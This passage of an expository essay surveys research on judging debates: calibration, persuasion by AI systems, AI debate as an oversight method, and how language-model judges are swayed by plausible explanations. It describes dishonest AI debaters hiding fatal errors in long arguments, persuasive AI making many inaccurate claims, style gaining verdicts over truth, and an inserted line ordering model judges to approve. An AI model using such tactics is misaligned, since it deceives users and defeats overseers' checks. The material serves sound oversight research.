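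Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that when people caught a witness in an error, she lost more credibility if she had been confident about it. A less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one. Tenney and colleagues suggested that people were judging calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches her accuracy.

Suppose two witnesses each answer ten questions that the judge can check, and each gets seven right. The first is certain of all ten answers. The second is certain of six, all of them correct, and unsure of the other four, one of which is correct. Both now say they are certain about an eleventh point, which nobody can check. The second witness has been right six times out of six when certain, and the first seven times out of ten. Six answers are a short record, but the second witness's certainty seems to be a better sign that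 the answer is correct.

This comparison works only if the judge can check some of the answers and someone points out the errors. A confident speaker may therefore keep her advantage if her opponent misses them.

In many debates, confidence about the conclusion can't be a sign of truth because the speakers didn't choose their sides. A tournament debater assigned by draw to oppose a ban would have sounded just as sure if she had been assigned to support it. The same applies to an AI system told to argue for a particular answer. How the debater's confidence varies from point to point may still be informative. The judge can ask which part of her case she is least sure of and what would remain of the case if that part were wrong. She may concede something harmless, so the judge should check whether the concession weakens her case.

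### What wins in front of an audience

These experiments change one feature at a time, whereas real debaters differ in their arguments, their delivery and much else. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate content from style in 118 Intelligence Squared debates in the United States. Panels of experts argued for and against a motion, the audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won.

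Wang and colleagues wrote a program that divided each debate into about 14 topics. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, one topic was the execution of innocent people. The program labelled each topic as strong or weak for each side. It worked out these labels itself, by searching for the ones that, combined with features of the speakers' language, best explained who had won the debates it was learning from. The features included pronouns, emotional words, questions, numbers, and how much a speaker responded to her opponents. To test the program, they had it learn from 117 of the 118 debates and predict the winner of the remaining one, and repeated this for every debate.

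| What the program used | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---:|
| Applause and laughter | 58.5% (69 of 118) |
| Applause, laughter and features of language | 66.1% (78) |
| The same plus topic strength, weakest version | 67.8% (80) |
| The same plus topic strength, best version | 73.7% (87) |

Always picking the side that supported the motion would have been right in 60 debates, so language helped to predict the winner. Topic strength also seemed to help, but the improvement ranged from two debates to nine, depending on details such as the labels the program started with.

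The figures also make content and style look easier to separate than they are. In a new debate, the program had to infer which topics were strong from the language speakers used about them. Some of the "style" was really content, since a speaker who quotes more numbers may have more evidence.

As a more independent check, three people who didn't know the results rated topics from 20 of the debates. Of the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44% as strong for the winning side and 30% as strong for the losing side, which supports the idea that better arguments help to win debates. But they agreed only modestly with each other (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a "strong" topic was one that seemed persuasive, whether or not the claims about it were true.

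Debaters used concrete words, formal words and negative emotion more often on strong topics. On weak topics they more often used "you", cheerful words and words with intense emotion. A judge shouldn't use these differences as a checklist. Speakers may be concrete because they have good facts, but a coach could also teach them to sound concrete without any.

Wang and colleagues' results on changes of topic are more useful to a judge. When winners changed the subject, they moved to one that was strong for them 61% of the time, compared with 54% for losers. When a speaker changes the subject, the judge can check whether she had answered the last objection to what she was discussing before.

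### When the evidence itself is for show

Careful judges ask for facts and figures, so a speaker who supplies plenty of them looks reliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI systems, most of which were trying to persuade them. The researchers gave the systems one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling a system to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the system was told only to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion.

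Many of the extra claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 62% of the claims accurate in the first case and 78% in the second. If we round to 25 and 10 claims, a listener heard about 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones in the first case, and about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate in the second.

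Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the falsehoods caused the persuasion. When they told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. Persuasion depended on the total number of claims, and inaccurate ones had no extra effect.

Among models given the same conversational training, larger ones tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate. But the models and instructions that persuaded people most tended to produce less accurate claims.

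In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for cash prizes. In typed conversations, the AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

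The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under these limits, the systems did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

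Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' advantage, because they used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Listeners could barely detect the false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had "lied or made things up". Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, though these percentages are rough with so few groups. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say whether people added up the claims, were more likely to come across one that suited them, or took a long list as a sign of a strong case.

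Participants in both projects gave their own opinions after a private chat, and no opponent challenged what they read. In the later project, the AI systems' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that doesn't help a judge who votes as soon as the debate ends.

An opponent can expose false claims, but answering them takes time. Suppose a debater spends seven minutes making 21 claims of 20 seconds each, and refuting one takes 40 seconds. In a seven-minute reply, the opponent can refute at most ten, with almost no time left to present a case. Tournament judges following the older WUDC manual would credit the remaining 11 if they were plausible, so making more claims than an opponent can answer can help a debater win even when some are false.

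Citing many facts is a good sign when the speaker gives checkable sources and the facts bear on the conclusion. A list padded with true but irrelevant figures looks much the same. The judge can identify the two or three claims that would change the result if they were false, then ask for the evidence behind them.

When he can't tell which claims matter most, he can pick some at random instead of checking the ones the speaker dwells on. If 62% of her claims are accurate, as in the GPT-4o conversations, the chance that three random claims include at least one inaccurate one is about

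1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76.

A speaker with 78% accuracy would fail the same check about half the time. So a judge who finds one error should check more claims before dismissing the rest.

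## How human judges fare when AI systems argue

Checking three claims at random works well if many of a speaker's claims are wrong. But if an argument has a hundred steps and only one is wrong, three checks will find the error 3% of the time. Researchers ran into this problem early, while testing the rules of AI debate with people as both debaters and judges.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

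*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string would move. Dishonest debaters evaded questions or used ambiguous words, and rule changes dealt with these tricks. But a dishonest debater could also build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find.

Their simplest example is a number hundreds of digits long that both debaters know is not prime. The dishonest debater says it has no smaller prime factors, because there are none below a certain figure and none above it. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, because finding a factor would take an impractical amount of computing. The honest debater can therefore only insist that there is an error, unlike Bob in Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, who won because he knew which half of Alice's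 count was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that finding a number's factors is much harder than showing that it isn't prime. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because almost every step the judge checks in a tangled dishonest argument is right, as every step is in an honest one.

He can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, since the honest answer to a hard question may need one too. Suppose an honest argument has 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each. He should then give the whole argument a probability of only

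0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step before they could favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask, but had no remedy. In their view, a judge can trust a long argument only if searching its steps would probably reveal any flaw, or if the argument would still hold despite a few errors.

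The later experiments with AI debaters are not evidence that this problem has gone away, because their debates were short. Some were only 600 to 800 words in total, which left little room for tangled arguments.

### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

The first tests of whether debate helps people were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges debates of one or two rounds about difficult reading-comprehension questions, and the judges became no more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which debaters could read and quote from a text hidden from the judge. Judges in that experiment did better with a debate than with a consultant.

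Michael's debaters were people, but in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI systems instead. They again hid the text from the judges and checked that quotations were genuine. Human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly, compared with about 60% without a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also cite the 88% figure in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

A hidden text makes the judge's task easier in one respect, because the text contains the answer and a genuine quotation shows the judge part of that text, whatever else the debaters say. Many real questions have no such text, so the judge must decide which of two accounts of the world to believe. Carro and colleagues tested judges under these conditions.

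### A gain of about ten points

They analysed decisions from 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few non-specialists follow, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can fly at the speed of sound. He then answered a narrower question. In the 1970s, did the United States ban supersonic passenger flights, or did it fund research into them and then give up? Most participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy argued for one answer in three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. This is how the judges' answers to the narrower question changed:

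| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The debate group happened to start nearly ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 35% changed it after the debate, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. The debate judges therefore don't appear to have simply guessed again, which would also have moved their accuracy back toward 50% but would have made them abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

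Including two more groups, who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, gives a more reliable estimate of the gain. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5, is smaller than the 16 points in the table.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Accuracy changed by 19 points more in the debate group than in the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap in final scores alone is 9 points and could easily be due to chance. Consultancy clearly raised judges' confidence, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve. Confidence rose from 58 to 68 with debate.

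Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. But the 58.4% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%. Its similarity to the 57.6% in the table is weak evidence, because the difference between the two figures has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

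Accuracy was highest when votes were weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Carro and colleagues calculated these figures by sorting 216 people who had already given their answers into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%, so weighting produced only two more correct groups out of 72. Results were mixed when language models replaced the human judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance.

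The questions probably favoured the honest side. Each false answer denied something that scientists or engineers had already done. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and the other could reply that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Few false claims are so easy to refute. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

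### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually come to a debate with some view of the subject. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, 45 of the 92 judges had chosen the false general statement. Their accuracy on the narrower question rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half were still wrong at the end. Among judges who had chosen the true general statement, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came from judges who started with a mistaken view, although neither group was large enough to give a reliable result by itself.

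Those opinions were probably weak, since few people feel strongly about exoplanets. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, which many people do feel strongly about. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true. A correct general view doesn't settle such claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may be too quick to reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

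The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions of each kind. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
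| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points, so strong opinions did not stop judges from learning. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for sceptics, and the figure for sceptics could be due to chance. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultants misled them more, not because debate helped them more.

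When a consultant argued for a falsehood, only 40% of mainstream judges who had started with the right answer kept it, compared with 61% of sceptics. Perhaps people who generally trust scientific authorities also trust a fluent adviser who cites papers. Debate gave mainstream judges some protection. They switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

Judges also had a more realistic idea of how much they knew after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their stated confidence was only slightly better than a constant 50% after debates and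 worse than that after consultancies.

These results are less precise than 448 sessions might suggest, because each person judged several claims and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. They are also little help in judging whether people resist storytelling, because the debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories, empathy or rapport, according to ratings by two language models.

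### Detective stories in four styles

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges could resist a tempting wrong answer, using four short mysteries with known solutions, each about a disappearance or a theft. In every debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the mystery had most often blamed. Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the mystery, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they chose correctly.

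There were 68 debates, one plain debate for each of the four mysteries and 64 restyled ones in which only one side's argument and rebuttal changed. Of the 400 participants, Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate.

| Version | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
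| First speaker restyled | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker restyled | 149 | 49.7% |

Half the difference between the restyled versions is 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Presentation therefore did move these judges, even though an opponent was there to answer it. How much each style contributed is much less clear:

| Style | What the restyled debater does | Shift | 95% interval |
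|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anchoring | Keeps measuring the case against one fact from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Reasons badly, for instance by treating two possibilities as the only ones | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Adds another supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

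With only 72 to 76 judges for each style, no single result was significant, and the data provide no evidence that one style works better than another. Length had the largest estimated effect, but it is the hardest to call a bias, because a judge who hears an extra relevant reason may be right to give it some weight.

None of the four styles is a narrative or a metaphor. The openings told the events in order, but they were the same in every version of a mystery. So the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a good story, although they weaken the argument that an opponent's reply cancels out the effect of presentation in general.

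The size of the shift also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. They tested each restyled version on six language models and rewrote it unless at least one model moved toward the restyled side and none moved away. Jargon would probably help an ordinary debater less than it helped in these debates. But training an AI system to win debates also discards what doesn't work, so the selected versions may resemble what judges would face from such a system.

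The experiment also didn't include a version with a changed fact, so we can't say whether 8.6 points is large compared with the influence of the evidence.

### Did the styling help the wrong side?

Comparison with the plain debates suggests that styling affected the two speakers less evenly than the average implies. Restyling the second speaker raised her share of the votes by 21 points, while restyling the first speaker lowered hers by 4. The second speaker has the last word, which might make her style count for more. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the difference between them is only just larger than chance would easily explain. Liu and colleagues used a statistical model in which styling helps both speakers equally. Under that model, 61% of judges would choose the first speaker in a plain debate, but 70.8% did.

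The more important question for AI debate is whether styling helps liars more than honest debaters. The published totals imply that about 60% of judges chose the correct side when it had the styling, and about 57% chose the false side when the false side had it. In the plain debates, 51% chose the correct side and 49% the false one. Both sides therefore gained about equally from styling, by 8 or 9 points each. This is mildly reassuring, but there were so few plain debates that even a 20-point difference between the two gains could have gone undetected.

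Judges were right in 51.4% of plain debates and 51.5% of restyled ones, so total accuracy alone would not have shown any of the effect. The same was true in the invented restaurant experiment.

### Could judges tell?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. In the restyled debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the plain debates, where there was nothing to notice.

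About 30% of judges in restyled debates correctly named the restyled side, and they chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%). But judges were asked to name it after giving their verdict, and they may have called the side they had just voted against the biased one, so the gap doesn't establish that spotting a technique protects a judge. Those who named the restyled side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%).

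Judges who said they had experience of debating or judging debates were no more accurate than others, and familiarity with the particular technique had no effect on whether people followed it. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confidence was a better guide in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where judges who put theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. Perhaps confident judges there had learned a decisive fact, such as the date of Concorde's first commercial service, while confident judges of the detective debates had only settled on an interpretation.

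### Speaking order and physical clues

Speaking first seems to have given debaters a large advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%.

However, the order never changed within a mystery. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the stories of a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those of a briefcase and a school trophy, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different pairs of mysteries. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 29% for the briefcase and 51% for the trophy, although the order was the same in both. That 22-point gap is as large as the supposed effect of order.

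Some evidence points the other way. When the six language models judged the plain debates, they found the culprit in 5 of 12 attempts at the mysteries where her accuser spoke first and in 8 of 12 at the others, so the second pair was not harder for everyone. But people and models may find different things difficult, and the only way to settle the question is to have half the judges of each mystery hear the speakers in the opposite order.

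The finding about physical evidence has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues classified the explanations of 242 judges. Fifty-six of these judges relied mainly on physical or material evidence, and 77% of them were right. The rest cited such things as opportunity, suspicious behaviour or a hunch, and 46% of them were right.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the diamond necklace mystery. The thief wore pointed heels, which left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the other 16. In the missing quarterback mystery, judges who cited physical evidence did worse, with 63% right compared with 76% of those who didn't. Only three judges cited physical evidence in the other two mysteries.

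Judges unsurprisingly do better when they cite the clue on which the author built the solution. This is a correlation, and judges may also have thought of their reasons after choosing, so it doesn't show that telling people to concentrate on physical evidence would make them more accurate. In a mystery with a planted clue, that advice would mislead them. Judges who cited physical evidence also sided with the restyled debater 69% of the time, at least as often as the other judges, so attending to that evidence did not protect them from being swayed by presentation.

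### How debate can help while presentation still sways

Carro's and Rahman's groups both found that debate made judges more accurate, and Liu and colleagues found that styling moved verdicts toward whichever side had it. These findings can both be true because the first two groups compared judges before and after they read the arguments, while Liu and colleagues compared judges who read different versions of the arguments.

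Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shift Liu and colleagues measured also applied to the questions Carro and colleagues asked. Judges start at 48.5% and a plain debate takes them to 58.6%. If the honest debater alone uses the styling, accuracy rises to about 67%. If the liar alone uses it, accuracy is

58.6 − 8.6 = 50%.

When the honest side and the liar use the styling equally often, average accuracy is still 58.6%, so debate helped by 10 points overall. It helped a little even when the liar used the styling. But at least 17 in every 100 judges would have voted differently if the other side had used the styling.

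In the detective debates, judges chose the culprit 51% of the time after a plain debate, hardly better than chance. This fell to about 43% when the debater on the false side used the styling. Liu and colleagues didn't ask judges for their opinion before the debate, so we can't say exactly how much debate helped, but it can't have been much. Their debaters worked from one fixed set of facts that allowed competing interpretations, and they were defending or accusing a suspect who had already fooled many readers. In the experiments where debate helped most, debaters could tell the judge something new, from a text the judge couldn't see or from general knowledge.

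This difference matters if developers train AI systems on the verdicts. On Carro and colleagues' questions, debaters arguing for the truth won 58.6% of the votes and those arguing for the falsehood won 41.4%, a 17-point advantage for being right. In the plain detective debates that advantage was only about 3 points, while the advantage from styling was nearly 9. An AI system trained on verdicts like those would gain more from improving its style than from choosing the right answer.

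## Whether language models make steadier judges

Training an AI system on debate verdicts takes far more of them than people can supply, so developers would probably use language models for much of the judging. Models don't get tired, but they are steadier judges than people only if presentation also sways them less, and the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on that.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

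Chun and Elkins tested eight models on nine cases with a clear rule: the mortgage application described earlier, two other loan applications, three grade appeals and three decisions about whether a hospital should treat a patient urgently. The mortgage applicant's credit score was 672, below the required 680, so the correct decision was to refuse the loan whether the file contained his hardship story or the neutral passage about a botanical garden.

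Across the nine cases, favourable decisions were 0.1 percentage points less common with the emotional stories than with the neutral texts (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). More intense stories did not have a larger effect. Chun and Elkins paired each decision made after a story with one made after a neutral text, and the two differed in only 194 of 6,734 pairs. The decision made after the story was more favourable in 88 of those pairs and less favourable in 106.

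Some of the neutral texts were not entirely neutral. In one, the applicant thanks the officials and asks them to apply their rules consistently. This request probably didn't hide an effect of the emotional stories. The rules required an unfavourable decision in six of the nine cases, so a reminder to follow them should have made the stories look more effective by comparison.

Chun and Elkins express their result as Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions:

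*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The study reports an effect size (*h*) of 0.003 for the models and quotes figures of 0.3 to 0.8 for people. About 35% of decisions in this experiment were favourable. From that baseline, an *h* of 0.3 would raise the share to 50% and 0.8 would raise it to 74%, while 0.003 would change it by about 0.14 percentage points.

The human figures come from other tasks, however. Many are from experiments that describe the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost, with no rule to apply and no hardship story. Even the closest comparison, with jurors told to disregard evidence they have heard, doesn't involve checking a number against a threshold. Nobody gave these nine cases to people, and people might also refuse a score of 672 almost every time. The models were steady, but these comparisons don't show that they were a hundred times steadier than people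 would have been.

When Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact as a control, the models responded correctly 82% of the time. The rate was at least 97% in four of the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals, where the models had to assess a student's documents. Because the models so often responded incorrectly to a changed fact in those two appeals, the stories' lack of effect there is weaker evidence of steady judgment.

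Instructions that made hardship stories inadmissible also helped. When Chun and Elkins removed that rule and put the story among the facts of the case, the estimated effect rose to 2.4 points in the applicant's favour (interval −1.1 to 5.8), so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter to a lender. They also tried three cases without a clear answer. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points (−1.5 to 17.9). That may be chance, but we would expect a story to work in such a case, because the rule is vague enough for sympathy to affect how it is applied.

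A more precise result comes from five immigration cases, where stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points. This effect was reliable but very small, although it reached 6.1 points for Llama-3-8B, one of the smallest models. But the models weren't steady in general. A single inserted line ordering them to approve raised approvals from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was practically immune to it.

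Two studies allow a fairer comparison because they gave people and a model the same case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) asked American federal judges to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. The judges' decisions depended on the defendant, and the precedent had no detectable effect. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. This fits Chun and Elkins's result, although it is only one case and one fairly old model. Following precedent also doesn't make the model the better judge in every respect, since a court sometimes has good reason to depart from it.

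### When a wrong answer comes with a good explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested text that argues for a wrong answer, whereas the hardship stories included no claim that 672 was above 680. The researchers showed 14 models an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer. The models had to decide from the image whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong.

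Each model judged the answers alone and then with various explanations, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. These are the average shares of answers that the models rejected:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

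A plain justification got many more wrong answers accepted, and persuasive arguments using 41 different techniques did no better. Three language models rated how rhetorical each technique was from 1 to 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how well the techniques worked. But even the most rhetorical technique averaged just under 3, so the experiment can't show what a highly rhetorical argument would do. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which persuasive wording raised the grades that language models gave to wrong solutions.

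An explanation made the models more likely to accept an answer only if it supported that particular answer. Generic text that resembled an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it, so the added length can't explain the result. Explanations also swayed models that had already firmly rejected an answer. Models accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

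The effect varied widely between models. When the judges saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points for the eight open models, which anyone can download. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, the three strongest commercial judges lost at most 4 points after a plain justification.

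Knowing the answer helped but did not fully protect the models. On 70 easy questions, they gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions when the answers came with no explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

### Readier to accept, or worse at telling right from wrong?

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company starts approving more false claims. He may have become worse at recognising them or more willing to pay. His decisions on genuine claims can show which. If he has become worse at telling false claims from genuine ones, he will probably refuse more genuine claims, but if he is more willing to pay, he will refuse fewer.

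Signal detection theory describes this idea with two numbers. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer looks, and that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one, further to the right, for correct ones. The judge rejects every answer whose impression falls below a cut-off. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, *c*, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative criterion means the judge leans toward accepting.

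We can calculate both from the rejection rates:

*d′* = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(correct answers rejected)

*c* = ½ [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(correct answers rejected)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre. The averages for answers with no explanation and with a plain one give:

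| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---:|---:|
| *z* of wrong answers rejected | *z*(0.424) = −0.192 | *z*(0.297) = −0.533 |
| *z* of correct answers rejected | *z*(0.233) = −0.729 | *z*(0.126) = −1.145 |
| Discriminability, *d′* | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The criterion shifts by −0.38, while discriminability hardly changes. Cai and colleagues calculated both separately for each model and found an average criterion shift of −0.39, with no clear change in discriminability. The models accepted answers more readily but were no worse at telling right from wrong. They were not good at this to begin with, since a judge with a *d′* of 0.54 is right only about 61% of the time when half the answers are wrong, even with the best possible cut-off.

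The harm from the models' greater readiness to accept answers depends on how many answers are wrong. In this experiment, overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the models accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. With the rejection rates from this experiment, accuracy would fall from 46% to 35% if nine in ten answers were wrong, and rise from 73% to 82% if nine in ten were correct.

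Model judges are a poor measure of progress because they accept more answers when a justification is attached. If an AI system answered half its questions correctly and gave no explanations, the judges would accept 57.6% of its wrong answers and 76.7% of its correct ones, or about 67% altogether. With a plain justification attached to every answer, they would accept about 79%. The system would seem to have improved by 12 points although its answers were the same.

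Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the instructions with ten of the models. Persuasive explanations had cut the rate at which these models rejected wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the models to judge conservatively raised it to 30.4%, and telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it to 27.5%. The other three instructions, including two that alerted models to the explanation or to persuasion, left it between 24% and 26%.

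Even the best instruction recovered only 6 of the nearly 16 points lost, mainly by making the models stricter. They also rejected 14.3% of correct answers, up from 11.3%, and discriminability rose from about 0.52 to 0.55. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 23 points for wrong answers and 15 points for correct ones, but it did not help InternVL3.5-8B. Anyone using such an instruction should therefore test it on their particular model, with both correct and wrong answers.

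### Why stories fail where explanations succeed

A hardship story offers a reason to bend the rule but doesn't change the credit score, so a model only has to compare two numbers to resist it. A plausible explanation describes the image as supporting the answer, so to resist it the model has to look again at an image it may not read well. Cai and colleagues' models were right only 52% of the time when they answered the main set of questions themselves.

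The explicit rule may have protected the models in Chun and Elkins's experiment, since the story seemed to have more influence in the "substantial progress" case, where the rule was vague. But the relevance of the added text could matter more. In the image experiment, models became more willing to accept an answer only when the added text explained that answer, not when it was generic. Difficulty probably matters too, because explanations had less effect on the easy questions. The two studies differ in all these respects and tested mostly different models, so comparing them can't show which differences explain the results.

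A single experiment could test how a written threshold, persuasive text and hard-to-find evidence affect models' loan decisions. Researchers could give the same models a set of loan files, half with a written threshold and half with only a general instruction to decide whether the loan is sound. Each file would also include a neutral text, a hardship story or a plausible but mistaken argument that the applicant qualifies. In some files the decisive figure would be easy to find, and in others the model would have to work it out from several documents. Some applicants should deserve the loan, so that researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes sound loans from unsound ones (discriminability) separately from how readily it approves loans (the criterion).

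If explicit rules protect models, neither the story nor the mistaken argument should have much effect in versions that state the threshold. If relevance matters instead, the mistaken argument should raise approvals even when the threshold is stated, and the story should have little effect in any version. If difficulty is the main reason, the mistaken argument should raise approvals mostly in files where the figure is hard to work out. Having loan officers decide the same files would provide the missing human comparison.

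Until someone runs this test, it seems safest to trust a model to be steady only on questions with a rule and a plainly stated fact. In the restaurant case, a model would probably ignore the owner's distress when deciding whether his premium arrived before the fire, but it might be much easier to sway on whether he started the fire.

### Two advocates and a hard legal question

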